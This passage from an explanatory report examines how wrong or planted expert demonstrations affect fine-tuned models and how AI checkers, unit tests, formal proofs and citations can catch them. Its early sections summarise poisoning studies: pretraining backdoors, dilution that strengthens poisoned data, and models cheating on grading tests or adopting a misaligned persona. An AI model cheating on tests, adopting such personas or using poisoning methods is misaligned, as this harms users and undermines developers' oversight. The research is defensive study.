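Training on good data afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the model that had learned insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the coding format, compared with 0% for a model that had never trained on insecure code. That is a large improvement, but at that rate a popular model would still give misaligned answers to many people.

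#### When dilution makes things worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which adding clean data made bad data more harmful. In a harmless version, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on 600 requests for a bird species, all from a user called Michael and each answered with a name that went out of use after the 19th century. Afterwards, at most 10% of the models' answers to Michael's questions on other subjects sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern names, this rose to more than 70%. The models answered everybody else more or less normally.

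This probably happened because the old names and the name Michael always occurred together in the original data, so the data didn't show which feature of the request called for old-fashioned language. The model mostly associated the style with naming birds. The clean examples paired questions about birds with modern answers, which left Michael as the distinguishing feature.

In another experiment, the bad examples showed an assistant cheating to pass a grading test, under instructions to care only about the grade. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 7% of the time under the same instructions. When the bad examples made up 20% of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 16% under those instructions but didn't rise under normal ones.

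A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a small model on that batch alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the bad ones, and it disappeared in some experiments when the researchers used unrelated data instead. It also required a minimum number of bad examples, around 500 in one case. Clarke and colleagues mostly used two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and haven't tested full fine-tuning on larger ones.

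#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also correct what a model learned from a wrong demonstration, if the grader is right and the model still sometimes gives the right answer. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model solves a programming task correctly 30% of the time. Among 64 attempts, some will almost certainly pass the tests, and training will make solutions like those more likely. If fine-tuning has reduced the chance to 1%, there is a 53% chance that all 64 attempts will fail (0.99⁶⁴), leaving that round of training with no correct attempt to reward.

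For code, this is a strong reason to think that a few wrong demonstrations do little lasting damage, because automatic tests can correct the model many thousands of times. There is no automatic test for the enoxaparin dose, so a grader uses a rubric. If the doctor who wrote the wrong demonstration also wrote the rubric, reinforcement learning will strengthen the error.

A bad grader can also cause broad harm. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded wrong advice or insecure code, and the model became misaligned in several of the subjects they tested. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as one with a "bad boy persona".

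### Comparing the doses

The table compares the amounts of bad data in these experiments with the 20 planted errors.

| Experiment | Stage | Bad examples | Share of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 planted errors | Demonstrations | 20 | 0.2% | Unknown |
| Sun and colleagues | Demonstrations | 10 | 1% | Chosen content in 39% of relevant responses on average |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 100 | under 0.0015% of tokens | No backdoor |
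| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 | 0.00016–0.0035% of tokens | Backdoor in models of every size |
| Clarke and colleagues, cheating examples | Demonstrations | 194 | 20% | Misaligned answers rose from 7% to 16% under the same instructions as in training |
| Wang and colleagues, health | Demonstrations | 1,500 | 25% | Broad misalignment |
| Wang and colleagues, code | Demonstrations | 4,500 | 75% | Mild broad misalignment |

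Twenty planted errors are very unlikely to change a model's behavior broadly. The health experiment used 1,500 wrong answers, and even the early internal signal appeared only with 300. If 100 contractors each wrote 100 of the 10,000 demonstrations, 25 of them would have to get every answer wrong for 25% of the demonstrations to be wrong.

Carelessness could bring the share of wrong answers closer to that level than one saboteur could. FutureHouse judged 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam to be wrong, and Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 42% of the FrontierMath problems. The questions were unusually difficult, and many of the flaws were missing assumptions rather than bad advice, so a model trained on similar material wouldn't necessarily become misaligned. But a developer who fine-tunes a model mainly on hard, poorly checked answers has more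 reason to test its general conduct than the figure of 20 in 10,000 would suggest.

It is much more plausible that the model would learn a specific false claim. Ten corrupted demonstrations changed the models' creative writing, and here there are 20. If the 20 planted errors concern unrelated subjects, each is a single example set against everything else the model has learned, and most will probably have little effect. If all 20 give the same wrong dose for one drug, and no other contractor has written about that drug, the situation is closer to the creative-writing experiment. The main uncertainty is how strongly the model's earlier training favors the right answer. Developers tend to buy demonstrations on questions that their model gets wrong, so that training may be weakest on the subjects the errors cover.

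## Checking expert work with AI models and formal tests

In the example with 10,000 demonstrations, a specialist's review costs $100 per item and misses 60% of the planted errors. A developer could cut this cost by having an AI model look for errors and paying specialists to review only the items it flags. The developer could also ask contractors for work in a form that a program can check, such as code with tests.

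### The steps of an AI check

Suppose a doctor submits a demonstration that recommends 80 mg of enoxaparin twice a day. The checking model first answers the question several times without seeing the demonstration, because a confident explanation might bias its answers. Software then compares the model's answers with the doctor's. If most of the model's answers are once a day, the model searches the drug's label and the medical literature for a passage that settles the question. A specialist then reviews both answers and the passage and makes the final decision.

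Zhai and colleagues combined AI attempts and expert rulings in a similar way when they rechecked Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic (2026) divides software security work similarly. Claude looks for vulnerabilities, and outside security firms examine its findings and notify the code's maintainers.

AI judges can fail to recognise that two answers are equivalent. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied two AI judges that compared models' answers to olympiad-level maths problems with the official ones. One official answer was a long sum, which the model had simplified to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are equal, but the weaker judge marked the model's answer wrong because the formulas had different structures.

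Another problem asked for pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The official answer listed four pairs but left out (9, 2), for which mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, or 5 × 17. The model gave a complete answer, but the stronger judge marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the official answer as correct. That rule is reasonable for scoring a model, but a company looking for the expert's mistakes can't use it.

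### Errors in scientific papers

Most recent tests of AI checkers use scientific papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and then to remove false alarms from the list. They inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five papers that team members had co-written, and the checker caught 60% of them.

An AI checker run on 2,500 published AI papers reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. In one paper, it caught a dataset size given as 30 million pairs, when the real number was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the real size in training.

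The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%), but considered only 86 of these substantive. A specialist would have to read nearly four reports for each substantive mistake. If the checker reported mistakes in demonstrations as often as it did in these papers, it also wouldn't help in choosing which demonstrations to send to a specialist.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI reviewers on 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Models had inserted 357 errors into the papers, ranging from a flipped sign in a minor term to a cited conclusion that was reversed. The best system in astrophysics, the researchers' own Skepthical, caught 71% of the errors. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81%.

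The share of errors caught varied widely with the model and the instructions. When the researchers simply asked for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. They also tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. Given the same short request, it read each paper and replied, catching 29% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran its own numerical checks and caught 61%.

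Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper. Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning, several models did about as well as Skepthical without reading the sources, probably because their training had covered that literature better. A developer buying data in an obscure specialty should probably expect results closer to those in astrophysics.

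Weaker models do much worse. Two small models that other researchers had trained or adapted to review papers caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the model Pixtral-Large caught at most 18% of 145 verified manuscript errors in an ordinary review and 25% when told to verify the paper. A company's claim that an AI has checked its work is therefore almost meaningless unless the company says which model it used and how.

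AI has had some success at finding mistakes that nobody inserted on purpose. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published maths papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. One was in a proof that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written. This is weak evidence about the catch rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the other papers contain.

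#### Counting false alarms

Researchers report false alarms in ways that are easy to confuse. Zubeldia and colleagues report them as a share of all flags. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers without inserted errors, and only three were clearly false. The rest pointed to flaws already in the papers or to issues the AI judges could not clearly settle. But that is still about seven flags per paper, so a company that sent every flagged paper to a specialist might have to send nearly all of them.

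Reliability also varied by subject. Among the leading systems, the share of flags that were clearly false was 3% for general issues, 30% for mathematics in astrophysics and 67% for mathematics in machine learning. AI judges made most of these rulings, and a human check of whether reviewers had detected the inserted errors covered only one paper.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which researchers asked whether published articles contained "clear errors" and Google's Gemma 3 27B model answered yes for almost all of them. Some of those articles surely did contain errors, but a model that nearly always answers yes can't help anyone decide which articles to check.

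### Clinical texts and contracts

On the altered clinical texts, OpenAI's o1-preview caught nearly all the errors but also flagged most of the correct texts. This false alarm rate, the share of correct items that are flagged, is the measure a data company needs.

Newer models seem to be much better at related work. Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that GPT and Claude models catch many more errors in medical studies than human reviewers do, and work faster. The Russian science magazine N + 1 (2026), probably describing the same research, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99% on methodological errors in clinical studies. The BMJ's reviewers caught about 30% of such errors. Such a model's usefulness to a data company would also depend on its false alarm rate.

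| Checker | Material | Inserted errors caught | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, two steps | AI papers | 60% | 17% of flags | Bianchi and colleagues |
| Skepthical | Astrophysics papers | 71% | 3% of flags | Zubeldia and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | Machine-learning papers | 81% | 13% of flags | Zubeldia and colleagues |
| o1-preview | Clinical texts | 95% | 62% of correct texts | Ben Abacha and colleagues |

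None of these experiments used contracts. A model can probably detect contradictions between clauses, much as it detects contradictions in a paper. The results for papers don't show whether it would also detect that a clause is unenforceable in a particular state.

### How false alarms eat the saving

Suppose 1% of demonstrations are wrong, and an AI checker flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 demonstrations, it flags 8 of the 10 wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 correct ones. A specialist then has to review about 58 demonstrations, of which only 8 are wrong.

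The table shows how the bill grows with the false alarm rate if the specialist charges $100 per flagged item. The last row uses o1-preview's rate.

| Correct items wrongly flagged | Flags per 1,000 items | Share of flags that are right | Cost of the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 100% | $800 |
| 5% | 58 | 14% | $5,800 |
| 25% | 256 | 3% | $25,600 |
| 62% | 622 | 1% | $62,200 |

Having specialists review all 1,000 items would cost $100,000 and, at a 40% catch rate, find only 4 of the errors. If they review only flagged items, a 5% false-alarm rate makes the review cost seven times what it would with no false alarms, but most of the saving over full review remains. At a 62% false-alarm rate, the saving is still more than a third of the cost of full review, but specialists must reject 77 flags for every correct one.

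Lapses in the specialist's attention may be a bigger problem than the fee. Someone who has just dismissed six false alarms may dismiss the seventh flag too quickly. If specialists dismiss half of the justified flags, the company finds 4 errors, the same as with full review. If they also uphold a tenth of the false alarms, they spoil or discard about 5 correct demonstrations.

A second model can reduce the specialist's workload by filtering the first model's flags, as in the checker Bianchi and colleagues built. If the second model removed 80% of the false alarms and only 10% of the justified flags, the specialist would see about 17 items, 7 of them wrong. Filtering works less well if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

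The rarer the errors are, the less likely each flag is to be right. If only planted errors count, and they make up 0.2% of items, about 3% of flags are right. Finding one planted error would then cost about $3,200 in specialists' fees, far less than the $125,000 for random review. But this assumes the checker catches 80% of planted errors, which nobody has shown. Harmful training data can pass automated screening, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026).

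### Unit tests

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose a programmer writes a function that takes a patient's weight and kidney clearance and returns an enoxaparin dose. The function should switch to once-daily dosing below 30 mL per minute, but the programmer has set the threshold at 20. Tests with clearances of 15 and 60 will both pass. A test at 25 would expose the error, unless the programmer believes the threshold is 20 and writes the expected answer to match.

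Passing tests show that a program gives the expected results on the inputs tested. This is useful and takes almost no effort to check, but it doesn't show whether the expected results are correct or what the program does on other inputs. A reviewer can add tests, although someone has to know the correct answer to each.

Some tools automatically generate inputs and look for obvious failures such as crashes. They miss most logic bugs, such as the wrong kidney threshold, in which the program runs normally but breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Language models are the first kind of check, so using them to cover what the tests leave out also brings back their false alarms.

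### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The author writes a precise statement and a proof in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. The result doesn't depend on the author's honesty or skill. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it. The checker will also reject an invalid proof from a contractor who wants to deceive the developer.

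Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of inputs and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that the test programs for 239 entry points into the libraries would exit normally on every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not establish the same result.

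The work took a few weeks, during which Claude patched some bugs. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of one type of computer. They don't cover other ways of using the libraries, and they don't show that the libraries produce correct results. For example, a dose calculator that always doubled the dose could still be proven never to crash.

#### Proving the wrong statement

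A developer could ask for a stronger proof, such as one that the calculator always follows the prescribing rule. Somebody then has to write that rule as a formal statement. If they write 20 instead of 30, the kernel will accept a valid proof that the program follows the wrong rule.

Something like this seems to have happened in cryptography. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the formally verified code of libcrux, a cryptography library made by Cryspen. One was a wrong specification for a step of ML-KEM, an encryption standard. The two companies were in a bitter public dispute, so this is a critic's account. Cryspen maintains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that, in its experience, large verified components have remained free of bugs, and the bugs have appeared in the unverified code around them. On either account, a company that accepts a proof still needs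 people to review what the proof doesn't cover.

As models get better at writing proofs, more of the remaining work is specifying what to prove and checking that the specification is right. Claude wrote a 13-million-line machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). Nobody has to read those lines to trust the result, and the theorem fits in one sentence that a schoolchild can check. Most useful software is harder to describe. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct tried to formalise a research paper. People had to compare the definitions and theorem statements with the paper by hand, and preparing these was the main human bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifying what to prove.

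Checking proofs in Lean could save experts a lot of time on mathematical training data, because a reviewer would check a short statement instead of a long solution. But a proof can depend on results that nobody has written in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that grew to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the formal version had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. Models translated 18 of that benchmark's 68 problem statements into Lean, and Epoch AI sought further expert review because the translations might contain errors.

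### Traceable citations

A doctor can't formally prove that 30 mL per minute is the right threshold, but can quote the sentence in the drug's label and say where it is. A generalist or a program can then confirm that the label exists and contains that sentence, which mostly requires reading rather than medical knowledge.

Checking that a cited source contains a sentence doesn't establish whether the sentence applies to this patient or whether the source is correct and up to date. The person who wrote the ampoule question in Humanity's Last Exam cited a real chapter but probably misapplied it, so confirming that the chapter exists would have made the wrong answer seem more credible.

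Automatic checks are much more reliable for a broken reference than for a doubtful one. The tool described in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) caught 67 of 68 broken citations and cross-references that its developers had inserted into papers, with no false alarms. When they ran the full set of checks on the papers, an AI judge rated 60% of the 379 top findings false and only 14% correct. Many references lacked a standard identifier, and the tool's simple search by title often went wrong. A company can avoid many of these errors by requiring contractors to give an identifier and the exact passage with each citation.

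### How little of medicine and law fits

Formal tests can check only part of an answer to the enoxaparin question, even though it is unusually easy to check. A program can verify the clearance calculation, and a quotation from the label can support the threshold. A program can also confirm that the answer mentions bleeding, but not that the warning is adequate for a frail 78-year-old or that he should get the drug at all.

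In law, software can confirm that a cited case exists, that a quotation matches the judgment and that a deadline is calculated correctly. It can't prove that a court will enforce a non-compete clause when earlier courts have disagreed. Much of what clients pay lawyers for is similarly hard to check, such as predicting how a judge will weigh the facts or deciding which risk to accept. Zubeldia and colleagues' science benchmark also leaves out questions such as whether the experiments were adequate, partly because these generally have no clear right answer.

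### Objections to AI checkers

A model may share the expert's mistake. For example, both may have learned an outdated guideline, since the model trained on texts that experts wrote. Suppose a model misses the 30% of errors it shares with the expert and catches 80% of the rest. It then catches 56% of all errors, and about two-thirds of those it misses are shared.

Using models from several developers should help, but how much is unclear. Skepthical combined models from three developers and caught 71% of the astrophysics errors, while GPT-5.5 alone caught 69% with a shorter version of the detailed instructions. Different models can also make the same mistake. When a model rightly replied that it lacked the information to solve 28 maths problems with a missing diagram, one of the two judge models studied by Ballon and colleagues marked all 28 replies wrong, and the other marked 27 wrong. Having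 the checker read current sources would probably correct its outdated information better than adding more models with similar training.

The contractor may also have used a chatbot to write the item. If the same chatbot checks it, its agreement is almost no evidence that the item is correct. A company can choose a checker from another developer, although it may not know which chatbot the contractor used. It can also give more weight to sources and tests than to agreement, because a unit test or a proof is equally good evidence whoever wrote the answer.

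A model's disagreement with an expert is weak evidence that the expert is wrong when the model knows less than the expert. If experts are right on 90% of questions, a model is right on 30%, and the two make independent mistakes and never give the same wrong answer, they disagree on 73% of the questions. The expert is wrong in 14% of those cases (0.1 / 0.73), barely more than the 10% error rate across all questions. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they disagree on 14.5% of questions, and the expert is wrong in 69% of those.

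If the checker is the same model that the questions had to defeat, it will disagree with the expert's answer on almost every good question. Mathematicians examined 100 disagreements between the two maths judges and found that 14 involved errors in the dataset. In the rest, the weaker judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. Still, a model can sometimes find an error without knowing the answer, for example by noticing that a sum is wrong or that two steps contradict each other. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath exposed mistakes that expert mathematicians had missed.

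If the model is more accurate than the expert, the developer may not need the expert's demonstration. This seems largely true for questions with a short, definite answer. A model that is correct 95% of the time could write better demonstrations than experts who are correct 90% of the time, and probably for less money. The experts would still be useful as a second source, because independent mistakes rarely coincide, but the developer could pay them to settle conflicts instead of writing every item.

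The objection is weaker when the expert contributes something no model could have learned, such as an unpublished laboratory result or the way a particular hospital handles a rare emergency. Those demonstrations are worth buying even for a developer that already has an excellent model. But an AI checker has no source to search when reviewing them, and no good answer of its own to compare them with.
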